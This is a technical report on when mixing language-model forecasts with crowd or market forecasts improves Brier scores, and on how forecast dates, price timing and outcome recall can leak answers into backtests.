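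Partial corrections reduce this risk. Tiwari and colleagues estimate one correction from all questions and another from each source, then give the source's own estimate a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions. They use this rule to combine crowd and model forecasts, but it also works for the crowd alone. The best constant in place of 50 is p(1 − p)/v, where p is the forecast probability and v is the variance of the true errors between sources. For forecasts near 70%, 50 is the right constant if those errors have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the constant should be 525, and the estimate from a source with 50 resolved questions should get less than a tenth of the weight.

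## When does mixing a model's forecast with the crowd's beat both?

Recalibration adjusts a crowd forecast based on the number itself, and sometimes the topic or the time left. A language model can read the individual question, so its forecast may contain evidence that recalibration can't supply. The simplest way to use that evidence is a weighted average, such as 80% of the crowd's forecast plus 20% of the model's. This average can beat both forecasts even if the model is clearly worse than the crowd, because the model only has to forecast higher than the crowd when the crowd is too low and lower when it is too high.

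### The mixing condition

Let c be the crowd forecast, q the model's forecast and y the outcome. The crowd's error is e = c − y, and the model's disagreement with the crowd is d = q − c. If the model gets a mixing weight of w, the mixture is c + wd and its error is e + wd. The mixture's expected Brier score is therefore

E[e²] + 2wE[de] + w²E[d²],

where E stands for the average over questions. The first term is the crowd's own score. The last term is never negative, so giving the model a positive weight can only help if E[de] is negative, which means that the disagreements tend to point against the crowd's errors. The slope of the expression is zero at the best weight,

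w = −E[de]/E[d²],

and at that weight the mixture improves on the crowd's score by

E[de]²/E[d²].

Suppose the crowd gives 70% to every question of a certain type, but the true probability is 80% for half of them and 60% for the rest. The model distinguishes the two halves but moves too far from 70%, forecasting 95% and 45%. Its forecasts are 15 points from the true probabilities and the crowd's are 10, so its Brier score is worse by 0.0125. But the model always differs from the crowd in the right direction. E[de] is −0.025 and E[d²] is 0.0625, so the best weight on the model is 0.4. The mixture then forecasts 80% and 60%, which are the true probabilities.

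The same algebra gives a test that needs only the two Brier scores and the size of the disagreements. The model's own score is the mixture's score at w = 1, so it is worse than the crowd's by 2E[de] + E[d²]. If we call this gap G, the best weight is

w = ½(1 − G/E[d²]).

Two equally accurate forecasters should each get half the weight. A model that is less accurate than the crowd should still get some weight as long as G, the gap between their scores, is smaller than their mean squared disagreement, E[d²]. If G is larger, the model's disagreements tend to point the same way as the crowd's errors, and the crowd's forecast is better used alone. If the model is more accurate than the crowd, the crowd should get some weight unless the model leads by more than E[d²].

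Even an excellent model adds nothing if the crowd has already made full use of the information behind the model's forecast. The forecast then can't help predict the crowd's error, so E[de] and the best weight on the model are both zero. E[de] is also zero if the model just copies the crowd and adds random noise.

### Working backwards from published scores

Halawi and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.179 for their system, 0.149 for the crowd and 0.146 for a mixture that gave the system a weight of 0.2. Those three numbers are enough to recover the two averages:

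0.179 = 0.149 + 2E[de] + E[d²]

0.146 = 0.149 + 0.4E[de] + 0.04E[d²]

The solution is E[d²] ≈ 0.056 and E[de] ≈ −0.013. The system's typical (root mean square) disagreement with the crowd was therefore about 24 percentage points, and the best weight was 0.013/0.056, or about 0.23. The largest gain was about 0.003, and the weight of 0.2, which was chosen on separate questions, captured nearly all of it. Because the published scores are rounded to three decimals, the best weight could be from 0.20 to 0.26. A plain average of the two forecasts would have scored about 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone.

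The best weight was lower for weaker versions of the system. The version without fine-tuning scored 0.186 alone and 0.148 in the mixture, which implies a best weight of about 0.15. Without news articles, the scores were 0.206 and 0.150, which implies a best weight of about 0.06. Rounding makes each weight uncertain by up to 0.05, but the pattern suggests that much of the system's contribution to the mixture came from the news articles.

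The best weight also varied between questions. On the selected forecasts where the crowd was unsure, the system beat the crowd, 0.240 to 0.247, and a plain average of the two scored 0.237. The best weight for the system on those forecasts was more than half. So using one weight for every question is a compromise, like the single recalibration curve.

A developer has to estimate the weight from resolved questions, and luck in the outcomes makes the estimate imprecise. With N independent questions, this imprecision worsens the expected score by roughly the mixture's Brier score divided by N. For the Halawi system that is about 0.146/N, which equals the possible gain of 0.003 when N is about 50. With fewer resolved questions, estimating the weight would on average worsen the score by more than mixing could improve it. Estimating separate weights for smaller groups of questions raises the same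 problem in each group.

### Learning a weight for each source

Tiwari and colleagues tested such weights on their 4,974 resolved questions. They asked four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, for probabilities without showing them any news or the crowd forecast. The starting forecast, which they were trying to improve, came from a market or forecasting crowd for 4,454 of the questions. The other 520 were about economic data, conflict counts and similar series, and their starting forecasts came mostly from standard statistical models.

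Their method replays the questions in date order, using only outcomes known at the time. It combines weights fitted to all sources with weights fitted to the question's own source, using the n/(n + 50) rule described earlier. Finally, it applies isotonic recalibration to the mixture. Until 150 questions have resolved, the method returns the original forecast.

The best of the four models scored 0.0946 alone, 24.94% worse than the recalibrated starting forecasts' 0.0757. The best combination of the four models without the crowd was still 15% worse. But the full mixture scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement on the starting forecasts (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Since those forecasts were already recalibrated, the gain doesn't come only from correcting the crowd's calibration. On the questions with a market or crowd forecast, the improvement is about 3.6%.

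| Source of the starting forecast | Questions | Recalibrated alone | Mixed with models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.073 | 0.069 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions in ForecastBench, a public test set | 912 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a forecasting platform | 601 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 6.7% |
| Statistical models | 520 | 0.174 | 0.169 | 2.7% |

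The gains are statistically significant for three of the four market and crowd sources, but not for Polymarket. The sevenfold difference mentioned earlier is in the models' combined weight, which averaged 20% in the least busy quarter of markets and 3% in the busiest. In a simpler test on later questions, mixing improved the Brier score by 0.0020 in the least busy quarter and by a statistically insignificant 0.0001 in the busiest. Popular questions may differ from obscure ones in other ways, so we can't attribute a low weight to the number of participants alone. But a developer who has to set a weight in advance can use the pattern without knowing its cause.

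The models had no news, so their forecasts can't have reflected recent events that the crowd had missed. They more likely added information about how often events of each kind happen, which a small crowd may neglect. If so, part of the gain would be a finer recalibration that takes the question's wording into account. Leaked answers would also inflate the models' weights in the mix, although Tiwari and colleagues used only questions whose forecast date was at least 31 days after each model's stated knowledge cutoff.

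A single set of weights for all sources improved the score by 1.9%, so separate weights for each source account for a substantial part of the gain. Negative weights, which made up about a fifth of the total, also account for a substantial part, since allowing only positive weights reduced the improvement to 2.5%. A negative weight can make sense when two models share a mistake, because subtracting some of one forecast from the other removes the shared part. More flexible methods, including decision trees that could vary the weights from question to question, did slightly better than separate weights for each source, but the difference could be due to chance.

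Tiwari and colleagues also tested the mixture on 1,173 later questions they had set aside. It improved the score by 0.0023, close to the earlier gain of 0.0025. The 95% interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero, so this result alone doesn't confirm the gain. They calculated that reliably detecting an effect of this size takes about 1,800 unrelated events, and the later questions covered 947.

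### Can a model add anything to a liquid market?

The small gain on Polymarket came from models that could not search for news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search for news and make separate forecasts, a supervising agent searches again to settle their disagreements, and a final step moves the combined forecast away from 50%. The system made forecasts for 322 busy prediction markets on politics, economics and technology, at five dates for each market.

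The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and scored 0.106. These figures fit the mixing condition. With a gap of 0.015 and a weight of a third, the mean squared disagreement should be about 0.045 and the gain over the market about 0.005, which matches the gain the researchers found. But the 1,610 forecasts share only 322 outcomes, so the interval is too narrow if the researchers treated the forecasts as independent.

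The same comparison gave the opposite result on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. The system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.87, but when the researchers tested each question with weights fitted on the others, the mixture scored 0.079, worse than the system alone. One likely reason is that the system had already seen the market price. Alur and colleagues report that giving it the price improved its score on these questions from 0.085 to 0.075, which matches its score in the mixing test. The system's weight is also uncertain with only 76 questions, and its interval runs from 0.42 to 1.

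*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a newer test, found no benefit from mixing on active markets. It recorded search results for open Polymarket and Kalshi questions in September 2026, then gave those saved results to four models. It excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%. On the 144 questions that had settled, the average of the four models scored 0.219 at the last forecast date and the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). A mixture with a model weight of 0.5 scored 0.189, and one with a weight of 0.2 scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

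Those scores imply a mean squared disagreement of about 0.035, smaller than the gap of 0.043, so the condition fails. The best weight on the model's forecast would have been about −0.1. Over all forecast dates, the best weight is roughly zero, as expected if market prices already reflected the information in the models' forecasts. In a simulation, buying the side that a model's forecast implied was underpriced and selling two days later lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar for all four models, because prices tended to move further away from their forecasts.

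Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the four models, the outcomes and asked it why the models had trailed the market on their worst forecasts. In its answers, public information that the searches had missed accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information the models had misread. For one album, the searches found sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market put a 99% chance on more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. For another release, the models did better than the market. They raised their forecasts sharply when review scores appeared online, while the market stayed below 50%, and the event happened. Better searching could therefore make the best weight on the models' forecasts positive in markets like these, but 144 questions, mostly on sports and culture, are too few to show how often.

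The best mix can also give the market no weight. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) mixed market forecasts with those of the FluSight ensemble, which combines flu forecasts from many research teams. The best weight on the market was exactly zero for both the Brier score and the log score. The researchers chose the weight in hindsight on the full sample, which usually exaggerates the value of a second forecast, so the market is unlikely to help on new questions.

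### Should the model see the crowd forecast?

A developer can also show the model the crowd forecast and ask it to revise its answer, instead of calculating a weighted average. In principle this could work better than a fixed weight, because the model can vary the crowd's weight from question to question. A model that had found only the low sales projections for the album could infer from the market's 99% that traders had other information.

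Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of the time, forecast better after seeing the crowd's forecast. They used 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model first made its own forecast. The researchers then told it the median human forecast, explained the risks of relying on the crowd too much or too little, and asked it to revise. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

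Both differences were statistically significant, but Schoenegger and colleagues' test treated three runs on each question as separate observations. There were only 31 outcomes, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. They also gave no score for the human median at the time of the revision, so their result shows which of two ways of combining forecasts scored better, but not whether either beat the crowd.

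Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, gave the model more specific instructions. They used 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would say a particular word, such as "tariff", in its next earnings call. A week before each call, GPT-5.1 received recent news and the transcript of the previous call. In "market-conditioned prompting", it also received the market price and was told to judge whether the price was too high, too low or fair, and to lean towards it when uncertain. The final forecast was 70% the market price and 30% the model's forecast.

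| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.1991 |
| Model given the price with no special instructions | 0.1674 |
| Model told to revise the price | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| 70% market, 30% model told to revise the price | 0.1392 |

The instructions helped a great deal. Without them, a model that received the price as just another piece of information did much worse than the price itself. Even with them, the model still moved too far from the market, so mixing its answer with the price a second time improved the score. The scores imply a typical disagreement of about 12 points and a best weight of 0.27, close to the 0.3 that Kim and colleagues chose on separate data.

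The final gain over the market was only 0.001, which could easily be luck. A rough calculation from these scores puts the standard error at about the same size if the 856 markets were independent, and it is probably larger because they came from just 70 earnings calls. In the 70 markets where the model and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%, the price was closer to the outcome 42 times. The model was closer in 22 of the 38 cases with a price between 50% and 70%, but in only one of the 14 with a higher price. Similarly, in the Halawi results, the model was most useful when the crowd was unsure.

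Kim and colleagues didn't mix the market price with the model's independent forecast, so their experiment can't show whether revealing the price was better than hiding it and mixing the two afterwards. The independent forecast was worse than the market by 0.059, so under the condition, mixing it in could only have helped if it typically differed from the price by more than roughly 24 points.

### What does the model lose by seeing the price?

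Tiwari and colleagues compared the same models' forecasts when they could and couldn't see the crowd forecast. Seeing it made the models' own forecasts more accurate, improving their Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098. But it also made those forecasts less useful for mixing, since the most that mixing could improve on the crowd fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

This loss must have come from the models giving up more of their useful disagreements than of their mistaken ones after seeing the crowd forecast. Smaller disagreements alone wouldn't cause it. If the models had moved halfway to the crowd on every question, d would be half as large, the best weight would double, and the mixture would be the same as before. The average disagreement fell from 12.6 to 7.2 points, which by itself should have raised the models' best weight from 0.13 to about 0.23, but the weight fell to 0.06.

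These models had no access to news, so they could not check why the crowd disagreed with them. A model that can search may use the market price better. On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, while the market scored about 0.096. Alur and colleagues did not test a mixture of the two separate forecasts. A plain average would have matched 0.075 only if the system and the market typically disagreed by about 25 points, which is more than they did in the test on busy markets. Showing the system the price may therefore have worked better than mixing the forecasts on these questions, though the sample is small.

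Other results for models that search are less encouraging. In the ForecastGym test, one model saw the market price while making simulated trades. This roughly halved its disagreement with the market and improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also shows its searching model the crowd forecast. The model scored better than the crowd on 200 market questions, but the difference could be due to chance, and almost all of it came from one of the two question dates.

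For most systems, it is safer to start with a forecast the model makes without seeing the market price. The developer can then measure how much the model adds, and can weight its forecast differently against a quiet play-money market than against a busy exchange. To test whether seeing the price helps, the developer can ask for a forecast, reveal the price, and ask again, as Schoenegger and colleagues did, then use resolved questions to set a weight for each of the two answers.

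### How does training affect the best weight?

A model's training labels also affect how useful it is in a mixture. A model trained only to imitate the crowd learns the crowd's systematic errors, so mixing in its forecasts can't correct them. It can still help by averaging out the crowd's random errors, as in the chess example.

With an equal penalty for leaving the crowd, the model in the earlier example learned to answer 65% when the crowd gave 70% and the true probability was 60%. The disagreement points the right way but is half as large as it should be, so the best mixing weight is 2:

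0.70 + 2 × (0.65 − 0.70) = 0.60.

The crowd then has a weight of −1. Mixing can undo the pull towards the crowd that the training objective created if the developer allows the model a weight above 1 and has enough outcomes to estimate it. These weights also double any random error in the model's disagreement with the crowd, so the best weight for the model is lower in practice.

Training a model only on outcomes doesn't pull it towards the crowd in this way, but the model may be much less accurate. The best outcome-trained model from Turtel, Franklin and colleagues scored 0.190 on Polymarket questions, against the market's 0.151. By the mixing condition, giving it some weight helps only if it typically disagrees with the market by more than 20 points.

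## How can the date of a crowd forecast give away the answer?

Recalibration, mixing weights and any claim to have beaten the crowd all depend on crowd forecasts from the right moment. A badly timed crowd forecast in the model's input may already reflect the outcome, so the model learns to copy it instead of weighing evidence. Used as a training label, it can teach the model a probability that was wrong for the forecast date. If the benchmark uses a crowd forecast from too late, the crowd looks better than it was, and if it uses one from too early, the model looks better than it is. The choice of date can also reveal the outcome by itself, even if the model never sees a price.

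### Halfway to resolution

Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within 70 days. If it happens on day 14, the question resolves Yes that day, but it can't resolve No until day 70. A developer who wants one crowd forecast per question might take the one halfway between opening and resolution. That forecast is from day 7 if the event happens on day 14 and from day 35 if the question resolves No, so any forecast date before day 35 means the answer is Yes.

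The crowd forecast doesn't have to hint at this. Suppose half of these events happen, and those that do are equally likely to come on any of the 70 days. By day 35, 25 out of 100 questions will have resolved Yes, and another 25 of the remaining 75 still will. An accurate crowd therefore gives 33% on day 35 and, by the same reasoning, 47% on day 7. The 47% forecast scores 0.28 on the Yes question, and the 33% forecast scores 0.11 on a No question. A model that has learned what the dates mean answers 100% and 0% and scores zero on both. It beats the crowd, but it would be useless on a live question, because nobody knows yet when the halfway point is.

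Removing the date from the prompt doesn't help if the prompt includes news, because the newest article shows the approximate date. An untrained model probably wouldn't guess how the developer chose the dates, but it could learn the pattern during reinforcement learning.

The Starship question shows the same problem with real forecasts. It opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, but resolved on 20 April. The crowd forecast was about 73% both at the start and in the last record on launch day, so its value didn't reveal the outcome. But the halfway point between opening and resolution was 18 April, and without a launch it would have been 23 April.

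### Dates fixed in advance

Halawi and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating forecast dates from the opening date and the scheduled closing date. If there are W days between the two, the kth of five forecast dates comes

(W − 1)^(k/5)

days after opening. For a 70-day question, that means roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The dates cluster near the start because questions are often most active then, and because some closing dates are much later than necessary. When a question resolves early, the researchers drop the dates after its resolution. An event on day 14 leaves the first three dates, while a No question keeps all five. On average, 86% of the dates remain.

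The model can still learn something from a date that remains. A forecast date of day 30 means that the event hadn't happened by then. This is legitimate evidence, because anyone forecasting on day 30 could see that the question was still open. If the probability at opening is p, then under the assumptions above the probability on day t of a question that lasts T days is

p(1 − t/T)/(1 − pt/T).

With p = 0.5 and T = 70, the probability falls to about 1% on day 69, and a good forecaster should account for this drop. But nobody on day 7 could have known that the question was halfway to its resolution.

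A forecast date is safe if someone following the question could have chosen it without knowing what came later. "Ten days after opening" and "the first day the price reaches 80%" both pass this test. "A week before resolution" fails unless the resolution date was public in advance, as it is for an election. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* mostly uses dates between a takeover's announcement and the company's expected completion date, which traders also knew.

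The way Halawi and colleagues average their scores partly reintroduces the problem. They average first over each question's remaining dates and then over questions, so a forecast counts for more if its question resolved early. In the 70-day example, the question whose event happens on day 14 has three forecasts, each weighted a third, while a No question has five, each weighted a fifth. On the first forecast date, a forecast of about 62% therefore gets the best expected score, although the true probability is 49%. The size of the effect in their data depends on how many of the early resolutions were Yes. It applies to both the model and the crowd, but it favours whichever leans more towards Yes early on. Giving every forecast the same weight would remove the effect.

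### Which questions have resolved?

Fixed dates don't help if a question is in the dataset only because it resolved early. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a model can detect that the test is taking place in 2025, it can infer that the answer is No, since otherwise the question would still be open. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% of those in another dataset, PROPHET, had resolved early in this way.

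In the 70-day example, a developer who collects resolved questions 35 days after they opened will find only Yes answers. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the developer could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. For a question with a deadline, this usually means waiting for the deadline even if the event has already happened.

A filter that depends on the outcome can also distort the comparison with the crowd. *Forecast-Dojo* removes events for which the market was nearly certain of what then happened. If 100 events have a price of 97% and 97 of them happen, such a filter removes those 97 and keeps the three that didn't happen. A perfectly calibrated market then looks badly overconfident, and a model can improve relative to it just by being more cautious. The market still beat all twelve models tested in *Forecast-Dojo*. A filter that uses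 only the price on the forecast date, like the 10–90% range in Afifi and colleagues' study, doesn't have this flaw.

### Prices from the end of a question's life

The last price before a market closes is easy to collect, but it often comes after the decisive news. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a study of informed trading before news becomes public, used a window that began 24 hours before each market resolved. This works for a football match, because the market resolves soon after the match ends. But in a sample of 725 markets on political, regulatory and similar events, the news was often public before the window began. Giving a model such a price as input mostly gives it the answer. The price is also an unfair benchmark, because the model has to beat a crowd that already knows the result.

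Even when a market's final price is still uncertain, a model trained on it can learn the wrong correction for earlier dates. For example, Le's corrections for political markets on Kalshi are larger when a market has over a month left than in its last hour.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, give the model only Reddit posts from before the forecast date and compare its forecast with the market price on that date, so neither the model nor the market has later information than the other. However, they set the forecast date to the day before the market closes. If a market closes as soon as its event happens, a forecast date long before the deadline suggests the answer is Yes. They also ran a test with forecast dates at 25%, 50% and 75% of each market's life, which has the same problem as the halfway rule.

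*Forecast-Dojo* has a milder version of this problem. It spreads three to ten forecast dates over a period that ends two days before the recorded close. Its formula gives three dates to a market that closes after 14 days and eight to one that closes after 70 days. An early day is therefore about twice as likely to become a forecast date in the shorter market. If markets that close early usually resolve Yes, early forecast dates will come from Yes questions too often.

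### Prices averaged over a question's life

Averaging all of a question's prices into one label makes the label less noisy but can bias it. In the 70-day example, an accurate market's price averages 31% over the life of a No question. For Yes questions, the average up to the event is typically 42%. The label therefore averages 36%, although the right forecast at opening was 50%.

This happens because the price falls as days pass without the event, and a Yes question stops contributing as soon as the event happens. If the developer instead averages over all 70 days and counts the price as 100% after the event, the average for Yes questions rises to 69%. The label then averages 50%, as it should. For the same reason, a later price can be a good label, as Lee and colleagues propose, provided that its date doesn't depend on the outcome.

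The Polymarket price histograms that Dai and colleagues use as labels for their calibrator cover this sort of period, from opening to closing. If markets close when the event happens, the histograms will be too low on average for a forecast made at opening. If trading continues after the decisive news, part of the histogram will lie near 0% or 100%, and the crowd label will already contain some information about the outcome. This may be partly why the calibrator did about as well with crowd labels alone as with both crowd labels and outcomes. The test is still valid in this respect, because all the training questions resolved before the test period. But the experiment can't separate what traders knew in advance from what they learned at the end.

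### When did the crowd score 0.061?

On the calibrator's test questions, the human crowd scored 0.061 and the best calibrator 0.125. According to a footnote, the crowd's score comes from "the mean crowd forecast", but Appendix D, which describes the data, gives no date for that forecast. For Polymarket, which supplied 1,194 of the 1,614 test questions, the forecast is probably the mean of the histogram and therefore an average over the market's whole life.

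An average of this kind can score far better than the crowd did when the question opened. Suppose a market's price is 50% for the first half of its life and 95% for the second, and the event happens. The average price is 72.5%, which scores 0.076, whereas the opening price scores 0.25. Since the calibrator had no news, the gap between its score and the crowd's reflects both the crowd's skill and its advantage of later information, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two. Comparisons between versions of the calibrator don't have this problem because they don't use the crowd's score.

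Dai and colleagues could answer the question with the price histories they already have, by scoring the market on a fixed day soon after opening. The opening dates in Appendix D are not suitable for this. For Polymarket, the opening date is either 30 days before the last recorded price or seven days after the first, whichever is earlier, so it depends on when the market ended for any market with less than 37 days of prices.

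### When the news and the price have different dates

A market price can be accurate for its own date but wrong as a label for news from a different date. Suppose a report raises the probability of an event from 50% to 80%. If the model's input includes the report but the label is the price from the day before, the model learns to ignore such reports. If the label is newer than the news, it reflects events missing from the model's input, which adds noise to training and puts the model at a disadvantage in a test.

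Levy collected each news summary and market price at the same time. Some readers still suspected leakage in the question about the ceasefire between Israel and Iran, because the summary dated from October 2025, after the 11 July deadline. Levy replies that the forecast date was the day of collection, so the traders had the same information as the model. Information is leakage only if it comes from after the forecast date, even when the question's deadline has passed.

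Market prices can also appear in the text the model reads. Levy checked 1,024 summaries, two for each of 512 markets, and found one that contained the exact market price and seven with figures close to it. Since the current price was also the label, those eight summaries gave the model the answer or something close to it. Ten others quoted old prices that differed substantially from the current one.

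When the label is the outcome, a price quoted in an article from before the forecast date is ordinary evidence that a human forecaster could also have read, but it undermines any claim that the model matched the crowd independently. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions often trade on prediction markets for years before they resolve. For example, traders on Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds such a market can copy its price. They suggest testing whether models improve on the crowd, so that the developer can show them the past price. Separately, Tao and colleagues found that search tools can return pages from after the forecast date.

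### A sound protocol

These cases suggest five rules for developers:

1. Set the forecast dates using only what was public when the question opened, and drop any that fall after it resolved.
2. Use the latest crowd forecast recorded at or before the forecast date, and never interpolate. If the price was 60% on Monday and 90% on Friday, a straight line gives 75% for Wednesday, even if the news that moved the price broke on Thursday.
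3. Cut off the news at the same moment as the price.
4. Use an outcome to fit weights or corrections only for forecasts made after that outcome became known.
5. Show the model the scheduled closing date, never the actual one.

For the third rule, the time an archive captured an article is safer than the date printed on it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) uses capture times for a collection of 17.4 million articles whose stated publication dates run from 1995 to 2029. The paper ties both the news and the market probability to one date per question.

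Tiwari and colleagues follow the second and fourth rules closely. They use the latest probability and the latest number of traders or forecasters recorded by the forecast date. For economic statistics, they use the figures available at the time instead of later revisions. They train their recalibration step on the forecasts the method would have made on each past date, without recalculating them using weights fitted later. Their method still has one weakness, which is that questions with deadlines can resolve Yes early but not No, so the first outcomes will contain too many Yes answers unless the developer also waits for each deadline.

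Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for the company's training service Tinker, takes the simpler approach of using only the earliest snapshot of each market, including its news and timestamp but not its price. The choice of date therefore can't depend on how the question ended. However, the prompt also includes the market's closing time. In the published example, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, that time is 21:06:41 on 9 July 2025, recorded to the microsecond. Such precision makes it look like a record of when the market actually closed. This reveals little about a match whose date everyone knew, but on a question with a deadline, a closing time before the deadline would suggest that the answer was Yes.

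The recipe also trains only on events that closed before 20 October 2025 and excludes 49 that were still open then, so an event with a December deadline could enter the training set only by resolving early. With this recipe, Brier scores on later questions improved from 0.200 to 0.171 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.205 to 0.153 for GLM-5.3. Some of the improvement may come from learning what closing times imply. A developer could check this by retraining without the closing time in the prompt.

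## What goes wrong when the model may already know the outcome?

Even with correctly dated prices and news, a backtest can be invalid if its questions resolved before the model's knowledge cutoff. The model may have learned the outcomes in its original training, so a good score may reflect recall instead of forecasting skill. Recall also undermines training on these questions, because it earns a higher reward than a forecast made without knowing the outcome. A mixing weight fitted on the same questions will also be wrong, because recall makes the model look more reliable than it will be on new ones.

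### What does a remembered outcome teach?

Suppose events of a certain type happen 60% of the time. A model that weighs the evidence perfectly answers 60% and has an average Brier score of 0.24. A model that remembers each outcome answers 100% or 0% and gets a perfect score of 0, so reinforcement learning rewards remembering over the searching and reasoning that Lee and colleagues want training to improve. On new questions the model has no outcomes to remember, but it may still answer confidently. Answering 95% for events that happen 60% of the time worsens the expected score by 0.12.

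Remembering reports that made the outcome look more likely can improve a model's score even if it doesn't remember the outcome itself. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes this as moving the forecast a fraction r of the way from what it would have been without the leaked information to the outcome. The squared error then shrinks to (1 − r)² of what it would have been. With r = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the error reduction that perfect recall would give, and with r = 0.3 it gets 51%.

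Training on outcomes can also reveal the answers to later training questions. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model is trained on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries, so the first answer gives away the second. Sorting the questions by date avoids this, but the model has then always been trained on events from shortly before each question, so it is trained only on short-range forecasts. The developer should also fit any mixing weight on forecasts dated after the last outcome used in training.

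### How does recall distort the mixing weight?

The Halawi results give realistic numbers for this problem because the test questions opened after the model's stated cutoff. The crowd scored 0.149. If d is the model's disagreement with the crowd and e is the crowd's error, the earlier calculation gave E[d²] = 0.056, E[de] = −0.013 and a best weight of 0.23.

Now suppose that the developer fits the weight on older questions, and that the model recalls 10% of the answers. On those questions its forecast equals the outcome, so d = −e. If the crowd's errors there are of typical size, d² averages 0.149 and de averages −0.149. Over all the questions,

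E[d²] = 0.9 × 0.056 + 0.1 × 0.149 = 0.0653

E[de] = −0.9 × 0.013 − 0.1 × 0.149 = −0.0266,

and the fitted weight is 0.0266/0.0653 = 0.41. On new questions, where the model can't recall anything, a weight of w improves on the crowd's score by 2w × 0.013 − w² × 0.056. That is 0.0013 for a weight of 0.41, compared with 0.0030 for the correct weight, so more than half of the gain is lost.

| Answers recalled | Model's score in the backtest | Fitted weight | Apparent gain over the crowd | Gain on new questions |
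|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.179 | 0.23 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 5% | 0.170 | 0.33 | 0.0065 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.161 | 0.41 | 0.0108 | 0.0013 |
| 20% | 0.143 | 0.54 | 0.0217 | −0.0023 |

The mixture's gain over the crowd on new questions disappears when the model recalls about 14% of the answers. At 20%, the mixture scores 0.151 on new questions, which is worse than the crowd alone. The backtest still shows a gain of 0.0217, about seven times the largest gain any weight could achieve on new questions. These recall rates are plausible, since GPT-4's recall rate on past political questions was 39%.

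Half-remembered answers are especially misleading. If the model moves halfway to the outcome on 20% of the questions, the fitted weight is 0.47, enough to cancel the whole gain. The disagreements on those questions are in the right direction but too small, so the fit raises the weight to compensate.

The damage also depends on which outcomes the model remembers. If the model recalls 10% of the questions, and the crowd's Brier score on those is 0.30 instead of 0.149, the weight on the model's forecast rises to 0.52. The developer then learns to trust the model when it contradicts a confident crowd, which is when a mistake on a new question hurts accuracy most.

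### Weights fitted on old questions and used on new ones

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined answers from 15 language models, with no human forecasts. The models answered questions from Manifold without any news. The study fitted the weights for combining their answers on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025, and some models may have remembered these questions. It then tested the weights on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

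The weighted combination scored 0.241 on the new questions, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A simple average of the models scored 0.313, but it was so overconfident that almost any method that moved it towards 50% would have helped. A small neural network fitted on the same older questions as the weights scored 0.264. Douven did not fit weights on uncontaminated questions for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much recall worsened the results.

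The study did find signs of recall in the individual models. All eleven models that had questions on both sides of their cutoff were right more often on the earlier ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of 156 earlier questions and 44% of 52 later ones. On the original 208 questions, five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than ten large commercial models averaged together, but on the 94 new questions it was only 9% worse. A developer who chose a model by its backtest could therefore choose the one with the latest cutoff instead of the best forecaster.

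### Why can a comparison across the cutoff mislead?

Other data show no advantage before the cutoff. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, also without news. The four Claude models did slightly better on questions that resolved from 30 June 2025, which they supposedly could not remember. They scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on those (lower is better), and between 0.196 and 0.220 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024.

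That result doesn't rule out recall. Three of the four Claude models had cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026, so their training data could have included some of the later group's outcomes too. The later questions also seem to have been easier, which can hide the effect of leakage on questions from before a cutoff. Two Qwen models with an October 2023 cutoff improved by 0.021 and 0.030 between the same two groups, about as much as the Claude models did.

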